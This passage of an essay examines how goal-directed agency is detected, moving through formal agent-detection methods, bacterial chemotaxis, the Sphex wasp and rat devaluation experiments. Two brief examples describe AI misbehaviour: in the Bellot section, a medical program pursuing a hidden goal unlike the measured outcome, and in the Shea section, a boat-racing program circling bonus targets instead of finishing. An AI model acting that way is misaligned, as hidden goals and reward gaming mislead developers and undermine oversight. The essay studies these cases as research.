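Orseau and colleagues tried a simple version of their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device. For one that went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were roughly 940 to 1 that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was also judged to be an agent. One that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like a device until they allowed for changes of goal, after which it looked like an agent. Random movement fitted both explanations badly, though the device explanation did slightly better.

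Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The method classed it as a device because the rule "turn if there is a wall ahead" covers everything it did, even though one could also say that it wanted to avoid walls. The method thus gives a numerical form to Bennett's reason for not saying that a thermostat wants things.

Kenton and colleagues object that the method fails for very simple behaviour. If a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, its policy is already so short that no goal could shorten it. They also object that the method would count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does. Both objections are weaker if one observes the system in many circumstances. If a mouse can reach the cheese from anywhere in a large maze, wherever the cheese is, describing its behaviour without a goal would take a long list of rules, which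 a single goal can replace.

By design, the verdict depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and how probable she thinks each one is at the start. Orseau and colleagues note that, with the ideal starting probabilities, the bias this introduces fades quickly as evidence accumulates.

### What an agent must know in order to adapt

Some kinds of adaptation are impossible without information about how the world works, although a realist, who thinks that goals require real internal states, may expect little from these methods because none of them involves examining the inside of the mouse. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that knows what has changed in its surroundings and has to choose well immediately, without new training. They prove that if it can do this for a wide enough range of changes, its choices determine a causal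 model of its surroundings, which specifies what causes what and with what probability.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best choice changes. Suppose somebody betting on where the cheese is has learned that it is on the right nine times out of ten, and is then told that, with probability r, somebody will make sure it is on the left. The chance that it is on the right is now 0.9 × (1 − r), so if he bets well he will switch to the left when r passes 4/9. An observer who sees him switch at that point can calculate the original 0.9. By repeating this with many combinations of changes, she can reconstruct the whole model.

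The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in its environment, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. It also assumes that the agent's choice has no effect on the environment. This is true of the man who bets but not of the mouse, whose choice moves it to another square. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the mouse's, because they make this last assumption mainly to simplify the proof. If the agent's choices are only nearly the best, they determine only an approximate model, which may leave out weak causes.

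In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Suppose an agent can take on any series of up to n sub-goals, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its policy determines the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For example, the mouse has a 0.75 chance of going where it chose. If δ is 0.1, the policy of an agent that can handle 11 sub-goals determines this probability to within about 0.20, and that of an agent that can handle 101 determines it to within 0.065. The proof lets the agent choose between two incompatible goals, and uses the fact that a competent agent will pursue the one it is more likely to achieve.

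This proof requires that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, that the rules never change, and that the agent observes the environment completely. It also requires goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on its next move even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

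These results support the realist less than they seem to. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a model of the world, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem would apply even to an enormous table that happened to list the right move for every goal. The proofs also take the goal as given, so they cannot show that a system has one. A mouse that only chooses between left and right can pass the causal test by learning which side is better, which requires much less than a model of the world.

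### Missing cheese and finely described goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases concern outcomes that the system cannot affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random pursues it as well as any other way of moving. A stone that cannot move does as well at getting cheese as anything in its position could. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse will fall in no matter how it moves, random movement is as good as any other.

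MEG gives all three a score of zero, because nothing that the mouse or the stone does affects the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the case of the stone. But they reply that, when the cheese is missing, every behaviour scores zero, so zero is also the highest score and every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. This is unconvincing because behaviours can be equally directed at the cheese without any of them being directed at it, just as people with no money are equally rich without any of them being rich.

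More worryingly, zero is sometimes the wrong score. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze seems to be looking for cheese, just as the cat at the empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse, but its MEG score is no higher than the stone's. The causal test can distinguish the mouse from the stone if the goal is treated as a disposition. If the experimenter puts cheese in different places in the maze, the mouse will go to it and the stone will stay where it is.

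Rajcic and Søgaard have a better objection, about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not accept cream cheese, or cheese it could only eat later. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it within a certain time. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide which description is correct.

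Experiments can answer many such questions. If a mouse ignores cream cheese, its goal is narrower than cheese. MacDermott and colleagues tested their score in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal in the far corner without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction. As the goal got bigger, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have reached it anyway. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better. The score can therefore help distinguish a broad goal from a narrow one, but here it was higher for a narrower goal than the one for which the policy was optimal.

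If any goal were allowed, the narrowest would always score highest. When a mouse never varies its behaviour, the hypothesis that it wants to make exactly the moves it makes predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by deciding in advance what the utility may depend on, for example the cheese but not the moves. Because the score depends on that decision, they treat it as a measure of how much evidence the chosen variables provide, and they warn that a low score may only mean that researchers did not think to measure the right variables.

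Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measurements reveal only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. This is true, but it does not make the results subjective. A train's speed depends on what it is measured against, but once someone has chosen to measure it against the track, the speed is a matter of fact. The same is true of whether the mouse adapts, once an experimenter has chosen her variables. Some results also hold under any sensible description. However finely one describes cheese, the adaptive mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves to the left, and the clockwork mouse does not. So whether a mouse is pursuing a goal can be an objective question even if there is no exact answer about which goal. For example, if a mouse has never come across cream cheese, there may be no fact about whether cream cheese is part of its goal.

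In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, two mice are after the same cheese, and each tries to anticipate the other. Working out the best policy for both quickly becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. But this is a limit on what people can calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. They are also willing to use these measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them.

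### Which goal the mouse has

Finding out which goal a mouse has is harder than finding out that it has one. If a mouse always goes right while the cheese is mostly on the right, it may want the cheese or it may just like the right-hand square. Moving the cheese helps distinguish these goals, but making the ice more slippery does not, because either mouse would then set off to the left. More generally, Richens and colleagues say that we can work out an agent's goal from its policy and environment, but to determine the goal fully we need to know its best policy in several environments.

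Beliefs make it harder to infer a goal from behaviour. Suppose the mouse goes left after the cheese has moved to the left. The natural explanation is that it wants the cheese and knows where it is, but a mouse that wanted to avoid the cheese and always believed it was on the opposite side would do the same. An observer can use behaviour to rule out some combinations of beliefs and goals, but can't rule out a strange goal without assuming something about the mouse's beliefs.

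*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what follows from such assumptions. In its main theorems, the observer knows the agent's utility function and has seen the results of each of the agent's options, and the agent's beliefs about those results are accurate. The observer still may not be able to predict what the agent will do in new circumstances, because she does not know how the agent thinks the world would work there.

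Their example is a medical program that chooses between treatments A and B. They construct two models of the disease that agree on all the observations so far, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. The program then has to treat patients after a second drug has changed their blood pressure. The earlier figures may not apply to these patients, because blood pressure and the disease share hidden causes. In one model, A works for 20% of them and B for 80%, while in the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The program might have learned either model, so its record with ordinary patients does not show which treatment it will choose.

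Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the observer can rule an option out, and show that watching the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities. If she knows that something has changed but not how, she can't rule out any option. The same is true if the agent has a hidden goal and she knows nothing about how it relates to the outcome she can measure. For example, the program might pursue its own idea of recovery instead of the test result that its developers care about. If she can assume that the goal and the measured outcome usually agree, she can again predict something about what the agent will do, though less than if she knew its goal.

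One reply is that these theorems concern what behaviour proves, not what it makes probable. A mouse that has gone to the cheese in a thousand different mazes might want cheese only in those mazes, but there is no reason to think so. This reply works well for mice but is weaker for a trained system. Training rewarded the system for succeeding in the circumstances its trainers observed. Many goals would have led to the same success, and the system may not have acquired the simplest one.

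Looking inside a system might settle questions about its goals that its behaviour can't. MacDermott and colleagues think that if researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might be able to identify goals that hold up in new circumstances. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this, because systems with very different internal arrangements can pursue cheese in the same way. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To support their view, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But a network's weights determine everything it does, so if the networks had learned to do different things, their weights differed in a way these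 classifiers failed to find.

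## A bacterium and the question of whose goals they are

The simulated mouse pursues cheese because somebody programmed it to, and a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C because somebody set the dial, but nobody gave a bacterium its goals. The common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) swims towards sugars and certain amino acids and away from some metal ions, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

Each cell has six to eight flagella, rigid corkscrew-shaped filaments that it rotates to swim. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, the flagella form a bundle when they turn counterclockwise and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run, at 20 to 60 micrometres a second. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart, and the cell tumbles on the spot until it faces a new, roughly random direction. With no food to follow, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about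 a tenth of a second.

The cell cannot choose which way it will face after a tumble. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that bacteria are also too small to detect, while swimming, which of their ends is nearer the food. The cell compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago, a finding that *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* credits to Berg and colleagues, among others. The cell tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it keeps going the same way, and more often when the concentration is falling, so it gets a new direction sooner.

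The bacterium makes this comparison chemically. Its receptors control an enzyme called CheA, which switches on a protein called CheY, and CheY makes the flagella more likely to reverse and cause a tumble. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the run continues. Meanwhile, a slower reaction attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which gradually cancels the effect of the food. The number of methyl groups serves as a memory of the recent past. Many models assumed that a tumble erases this memory, but Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri (2011) point out in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* that experiments do not support this.

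A modest bias is enough to get the cell to its food. Suppose it swims at 30 micrometres a second, either straight towards the food or straight away from it. If runs towards the food last 1.4 seconds and runs away from it last 0.8, the cell gains 42 micrometres on one and loses 24 on the other. One run each way and two tumbles take 2.4 seconds, so on average the cell approaches the food at 7.5 micrometres a second, a quarter of its swimming speed.

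Like a thermostat, an *E. coli* cell switches between two outputs according to what it measures, and each run changes what it measures next, but the cell has no fixed set point. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* describes how the tumbling rate returns to normal whenever the concentration stops changing, however high or low it is. The cell can therefore find its way whether food is scarce or plentiful. Biologists call this resetting "perfect adaptation", but the cell's rule stays the same, so it is not adaptation in the sense of the causal test.

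The rule can also lead the cell towards substances that do it little good. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* reports that how strongly a substance attracts *E. coli* is only loosely related to how much it helps the cell grow. If somebody replaced the sugar with a useless substance that affected the receptors in the same way, the cell would swim towards that instead. By the causal test, then, a single bacterium does little better than a thermostat. The clearer difference is that a bacterium will die if its behaviour never brings it to food, whereas a thermostat is no worse off in a freezing room.

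### Agents that keep themselves going

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), make this difference the basis of agency. They propose three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- The system is an individual, which marks itself off from its surroundings without needing an observer to draw the line.
- It is the source of its interaction with those surroundings.
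- It regulates the interaction according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody uses them together. A cell, by contrast, produces its own membrane, which holds together the chemical reactions that produce the membrane. Flint's definition of optimising systems left open which part of a system is the agent and which is its environment, and the cell's production of its own boundary gives an answer.

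Being the source of an interaction is harder to define. It can't mean supplying the energy, since that would again exclude the soaring bird. Statistical measures of influence do not capture it either, because somebody who dives off a cliff moves much like somebody who falls off it. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent modulates the interaction, meaning that it changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. If S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions, then:

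dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, because each side affects the other. In the third, the system can also change some of the conditions for a time. The diver does this when she pushes off from solid ground and puts herself into free fall. A bacterium does it by changing which way its flagella turn.

Norms apply to a cell because it can fail, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. If a cell gets too little sugar, the reactions that sustain it run down. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, says that in such systems goals take the place of equilibria. Because a cell at chemical equilibrium would be dead, it cannot settle there the way a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl.

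*Defining Agency* applies the conditions to several cases. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they serve no norm of hers. A kitten gets the warmth it needs when its mother moves closer, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. The thermostat, which the paper does not discuss, would fail at least two of them, since its parts do not produce one another and someone else decides what temperature is right.

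The example in *Defining Agency* is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, so how well it is feeding affects how it moves. But the receptors of *E. coli* respond to the food molecules themselves, whether or not the cell can use them. On the full definition, an agent's changes to its interaction with the environment must help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent. *E. coli* meets this requirement when it swims towards sugar but not when it swims towards something useless. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, because they define agency relative to a particular interaction. But the cell does exactly the same thing in both cases, and the second case still looks like an action, though a failed one.

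### Fires, bees and whole organisms

The definition may not be strict enough to exclude a fire. The heat of a burning log releases flammable gas from the wood, and the burning gas keeps up the heat, so neither process would last without the other. The rising hot air also draws in fresh oxygen, which changes the fire's surroundings in a way that keeps it burning. One could reply that the draught is just part of the interaction and that the fire does nothing to regulate it. This is plausible, but it relies on distinguishing interaction from modulation, and Barandiaran and colleagues concede that their account of modulation is incomplete.

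The definition may also be too strict. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so the sting does nothing to maintain the bee. It may help to maintain the colony, but then the colony would be the agent, even though the bee did the stinging. The definition can accommodate a hunger striker more easily. Barandiaran and colleagues count life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they allow for other kinds of self-sustaining networks, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits. The striker may be maintaining a way of life while harming her body.

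A more general worry is how survival gives rise to norms at all. A cell will die without sugar, but that fact alone doesn't establish that the cell ought to get some. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how writers in this tradition define value and norms.

Tyler Burge's account of primitive agency, also published in 2009, requires functional behaviour by the whole organism rather than self-maintenance. This separates a bacterium's swimming from digestion, which is functional but done by only part of the animal. Burge does not require the organism to represent anything, so his account suits *E. coli*, which has no way of representing where its food is. As Barandiaran and colleagues note, it can use only a series of changes in one quantity and has no access to its own movements through space.

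Burge's condition fits the bee well, because the whole bee attacks, but it is harder to apply to a single cell. The condition requires behaviour to come from the organism's central capacities for behaviour, which are fairly easy to identify in an animal with a brain. *E. coli* has no brain or nucleus, and its swimming depends on receptors and motors spread around its surface. Burge's account also needs an explanation of what makes behaviour functional.

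### A bacterium with no history

One explanation appeals to the past. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Ruth Millikan developed a related theory based on natural selection. On this approach, *E. coli* swims in order to find food because finding food helped its ancestors leave descendants that swam the same way.

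This explains why a cell that swims towards a useless substance is failing. The mechanism exists because it used to lead to food, and this time it didn't. The bee's sting has a purpose too, since colonies whose bees stung intruders did better. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* contrasts Millikan's appeal to history with Davidson's appeal to beliefs and desires. He argues that neither model fits every case and that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. A bacterium's swimming is a good candidate for the historical kind, since a bacterium presumably has no beliefs.

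A creature with the right structure but the wrong history poses a difficulty. Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into an exact copy of him. Suppose instead that molecules in a pond come together by chance as an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell. The copy runs, tumbles, reaches some sugar and divides. As *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains, theories of this kind hold that a creature's structure and present relations to its surroundings can't give its states content without a suitable history. If the same is true of goals, the copy has none. On Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, however, the copy is an agent from the start because it already maintains itself.

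A defender of the historical view can say that nobody should trust intuitions about something so improbable. But the view also has an awkward consequence for the copy's descendants. They will compete for food, and those that swim towards it more reliably will leave more offspring. On the historical view, the cells will at some point have enough history to have goals, even though they swim no differently from the first one. It seems more natural to say that the first cell was already trying to reach the sugar, just as Ludwig's five-minute-old man acts for reasons.

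We may still need a creature's history to say which goal it has. If the copy swims towards a useless substance, it could be looking for food and failing, or looking for whatever activates its receptors and succeeding, and nothing in its past settles which. The history of an ordinary *E. coli* supports the first interpretation.

### Purposes of one's own

Training an AI system is also a kind of selection, in which developers keep whatever scores well, so a historical account seems to give trained systems purposes too. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, which presents his paper "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own", Shea (2026) accepts that AI systems and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which are mere links in a chain of causes. But he holds that AI agents currently act for purposes imposed on them from outside, while organisms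 have purposes of their own.

Shea thinks the difference lies in how the purposes arise. In nature they arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", which he thinks has not happened in current AI systems. Bacteria suggest what this synergy could look like. Cells that swam towards sugar survived and divided, producing more cells that needed sugar and swam towards it. The behaviour therefore helped to produce the cells whose purposes it serves. A chess program's games also affect which version of it survives training, but only because its developers decided to reward winning.

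On this view, an AI system does not gain a purpose of its own by disobeying. Shea says the contrast holds even when systems start to pursue goals that conflict with what people want. Suppose developers reward a program for scoring points in a boat race, and it learns to circle the same few bonus targets without ever finishing. The developers did not want this, but the program circles because of a reward they set up for their own purpose.

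Shea denies that the distinction is a prejudice in favour of biology. Purposes of one's own do not have to come from living things, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI systems are heading towards having them. What would change his verdict, then, is a change in how their purposes arise. A population of programs that copied themselves and spread or died out because of what they did, without anyone choosing among them, would presumably come much closer to the bacteria. Shea thinks that people can also decline to go that way, and develop AI systems as increasingly powerful tools while living things remain the only source of purposes. (Shea's *Representation and Agency* adds that agency requires some unity of purpose.)

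Sheepdogs make it harder to separate imposed purposes from a system's own. Farmers bred them to herd for the farmers' benefit, yet a sheepdog that rounds up ducks in a park seems to be doing it for itself. If herding is both imposed and the dog's own purpose, then where a purpose came from does not settle whose it is now. One could reply that breeders only redirected purposes dogs already had, whereas AI developers start from nothing. That is a good reply for dogs, but it makes the origin of the first purposes matter a great deal.

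*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues, on the contrary, that natural selection is itself an outside designer. It claims that an organism doesn't cause the behaviour that selection has shaped, just as a robot lawnmower doesn't cause its own. But natural selection, unlike a lawnmower's manufacturer, has no purposes, so if finding sugar is anybody's purpose, it must be the bacterium's. Even if the goal is the bacterium's, the bacterium may have no say in how to pursue it.

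### Whether a bacterium has a choice

In the weak sense used for Mr Jones, the cell has options, because at any moment it could run on or tumble. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, asks for more, namely that different actions lead to different results. She measures this by "instrumental divergence". If T₁(o) and T₂(o) are the probabilities of an outcome o after each of two actions, and T*(o) is the average of the two, then:

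ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) ln[T₁(o)/T*(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) ln[T₂(o)/T*(o)]

Suppose a cell is swimming roughly towards food. If it keeps running, the concentration a second later will be higher with probability 0.8 and lower with probability 0.2. If it tumbles, the chances are even. The divergence is then about 0.05, on a scale from 0, where the choice makes no difference, to a maximum of 0.69. In a uniform broth, it is 0. So the cell's options matter when there is food to find, though only slightly at any one moment. But a cell that tumbled at random would get the same score in the same place, because the formula measures what the actions would lead to, not how the cell chooses between them.

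*The Deliberation Model* is about how an organism selects its behaviour. It expresses behaviour as B = f(Γ), where Γ is everything the organism senses, and focuses on what explains f. If natural selection explains it, the behaviour is "pre-decided" and need not be described in terms of agency. On this account, an organism acts for itself when its inherited goals conflict and nothing it has inherited determines which to follow. A gazelle grazing as a lion approaches can keep eating or run, and it may have no inherited rule for exactly this situation.

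*E. coli* faces conflicts too. It has separate receptors for different attractants and repellents, and it sometimes pauses when their signals compete. The receptors form arrays in which the state of one affects the output of the others. According to the paper, whether this amounts to agency depends on whether selection has fixed how the cell resolves such conflicts, and finding out would take detailed studies of individual cells.

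This sets the wrong test for choice. Suppose one cell has an unusual array because of an accident as it grew, and resolves a conflict differently from its neighbours. Selection did not determine its response, but the cell did not choose that response any more than its neighbours chose theirs. The paper also argues that no algorithm can settle behaviour in general when information is incomplete. But the mathematical result behind this concerns finding the best possible plan, and *E. coli*, which always has incomplete information, gets by on a simple rule that is good enough.

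DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, would drop the question altogether. They reject the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms. They are right that chemotaxis does not support that claim, since CheA, CheY and the methyl groups explain why a cell tumbles when it does. But Barandiaran and colleagues describe how the chemistry must be organised for a system to be an agent, without adding a further cause to it. A complete account of the molecules would therefore not show that they were wrong to call the bacterium an agent.

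## A wasp, a rat and the difference between habit and goal-directed action

A digger wasp does much more than a bacterium to get what she needs. Before laying, a female of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, then hunts down a cricket and paralyses it with her sting, which keeps it alive and fresh for her young. She drags the cricket to the entrance, goes into the burrow alone as if to check it, then comes back up and pulls the cricket in. In 1963 Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain, described what happens if somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and goes down to check the burrow again. She does the same each time the cricket is moved, and one wasp did so forty times without ever pulling it straight in.

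The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour like this, which looks intelligent until someone reveals the routine behind it. He thought people feel themselves to be the opposite. Dennett quoted Wooldridge's passage several times, and in *Elbow Room* (1984) he used it to describe a common fear about free will, that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

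The wasp passes the test of persistence because she fetches the cricket back each time it is moved. But if the story is right, she is following a fixed series of steps and takes each one whether or not it does any good.

### What the wasps did

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the story to its origins and shows that it is misleading. Wooldridge probably took it from a popular biology book of 1931, but he left out part of the same paragraph, which described an American wasp that pulled her prey straight in after a few trials. The forty repetitions come from an 1879 account by the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps began pulling the prey straight in, some after only two or three trials. Wasps in a third place inspected the burrow again every time.

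Later observers also got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested the American wasp on three days. She dropped the extra check after about four repetitions on each of the first two days and after seven on the third. In the 1930s and 1940s, Gerard Baerends found up to twenty repetitions in a species of *Ammophila*, a related genus that hunts caterpillars. Walter Teschner found only three or four in another *Ammophila* species. In the most systematic study, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps by moving each one's prey to up to 15 places around the burrow. Twelve went down to check every time, ten stopped checking and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

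The repeated visit may also be more sensible than it looks. Brockmann thought it helped keep prey from getting stuck in the burrow. Teschner noticed that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so they have to learn another way to turn before they can skip the visit. One of his wasps had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away before she could grab it. After six failures she seized it by the middle, held it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned.

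Keijzer suggests that the story is so popular because people stop seeing an animal as an agent once an experimenter seems to have complete control over it. If so, they are mistaken, because a dog is still an agent even though anybody can get it to run across a field forty times by throwing a ball forty times.

Moving the cricket could not have shown whether the check serves a goal, however the wasps had behaved. A wasp that stops checking may have learned that she loses the cricket when she checks, or the urge to check may have worn off. The Peckhams' wasp had to go through the loop again each day, which fits the second explanation at least as well. Baerends and his wife came closer to a real test when they changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests. The wasp inspected the nest before hunting, and what she found there affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day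 and the next. Her hunting therefore depended on what her larva needed, though a rule such as "if there are few caterpillars, bring more" would produce the same behavior.

### Making the food worthless

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that tests more directly whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe its steps:

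1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrived from time to time whatever they did.
2. The experimenters took the lever away. They made the rats ill after eating one of the two kinds, until the rats refused to eat it.
3. They put the lever back and counted presses, but delivered no pellets.

Rats pressed less if they had learned to refuse the kind of pellet they had earned by pressing than if they had learned to refuse the free kind. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. The rats received no pellets during the test, because a rat that got a nasty pellet after each press could learn on the spot to press less. Without pellets, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that the food is now bad. Every rat had eaten both kinds, earned and free, and had been ill, so a general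 loss of appetite or a dislike of the box would have affected both groups.

Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, derive two criteria for goal-directed action from experiments of this kind. The behaviour must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and on how much the animal wants the outcome now (the desire criterion). A rat could meet the desire criterion without meeting the belief criterion. If illness put it off everything in the box, it would press less as the food lost value, but not because it knew what pressing does.

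The value that matters seems to be one the rat has learned by tasting. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. An injection of lithium chloride then made the rats ill. In a test the next day, they did less of the second action than rats that had fallen ill hours after drinking, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test did less of the first action too. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on the value the rat has experienced, while the second is influenced by a simpler process that ties the food's surroundings to the food. A drop in behaviour after devaluation is therefore not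 always a sign of goal-directed action, especially when the behaviour comes just before the food.

An experimenter can also leave the food as it is and change what pressing does, which psychologists call contingency degradation. They measure the connection between action and outcome by:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues applied this to people pressing keys for coins on a screen. During training, pressing in any given second brought coins with probability 0.6 and waiting brought none, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought coins with probability 0.6, but waiting now brought them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3 and the best policy was not to press.

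Both procedures resemble the causal test for the simulated mouse. Devaluation is like changing the value of the cheese, and contingency degradation is like changing the ice. But the mouse had time to form new habits before anyone checked its policy, whereas the devaluation test gives the rat no chance to relearn.

### From goal to habit

Rats can also lose their sensitivity to the food's value. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluation reduced pressing in the first group. The second group pressed just as much whether or not the food had become repulsive, although a rat in this state will not eat a pellet it is offered. The usual explanation is that long training links the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing, and the food no longer plays any part. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour a habit.

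The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. On a ratio schedule where one press in 20 produces food, a rat gets one pellet a minute with 20 presses and two with 40. On an interval schedule, food becomes available again only after a delay, so most extra presses produce nothing. Perez and Dickinson give a common formula for this, Y = B/(tB + a), where B is the number of presses a minute, Y the number of pellets a minute, t the average delay and a a constant. If t and a are both 1, 20 presses a minute produce 0.95 pellets and 40 produce 0.98. In 1983, Dickinson and others compared the two schedules, matching the chance that a press would produce food. Devaluation affected the rats on the ratio schedule but not those on the interval schedule. Perez and Dickinson propose that an animal learns what its action does by noticing that more pressing goes with more food, which is hard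 to notice when extra presses bring almost no extra food.

This may help to explain an exception to Adams's result. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. Insensitivity can also come before goal-directed control, as well as after it. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports rats that were sensitive after 16 sessions but not after two or eight. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice with long training kept pressing for a devalued reward but licked less and checked less often whether the reward had arrived. The test therefore classifies individual behaviours, and the same animal can show both habitual and goal-directed behaviour at once.

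Researchers have found the shift to habit hard to produce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, in a study of 31 people who pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those with three days of training kept pressing for that snack, while those with one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that failed to find such an effect, two of which used Tricomi's task. In another of the five, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shocks. Students who had practised 33 times with each warning signal were no more likely to keep protecting that wrist than students who had practised twice.

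Molinero and colleagues also found no effect of extra training when they used contingency degradation. In their first experiment, 50 people practised with one key for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. By the test, they were pressing each key in about nine seconds out of ten. When waiting became more rewarding than pressing, they pressed the first key in 38% of seconds and the second in 36%. Two further experiments gave the same result.

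Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no difference between one day of training and three. Most people in both groups had hardly adjusted to the devaluation, which the teams took to mean that a single day is enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, since someone who has eaten too many crisps may be happy to earn more for later. They therefore used money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by turning it from a gain into a loss. The length of training again made no difference among their 107 students, but this time most people adjusted to the devaluation. Those who didn't had often misunderstood the instructions about what had changed.

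This is a problem for any devaluation test, because someone who still wants the outcome will keep responding, just as someone acting out of habit would. People may still form habits much as rats do, and override them whenever they have a moment to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people fell back on practised responses when they had to react very fast, but not when they had time to prepare.

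### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has its own version of this distinction. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and nothing about what the action leads to. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good that outcome is, and uses both to calculate the action's value when it has to choose.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* turns the rat's experiment into a task for such programs. Pressing the lever and then going to the food tray earns a reward of 1, and after the poisoning the same food counts as −1. To keep the sums short, we treat pressing and collecting as one action and give doing nothing a value of 0.

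The model-free learner adjusts the value Q of pressing after each press:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

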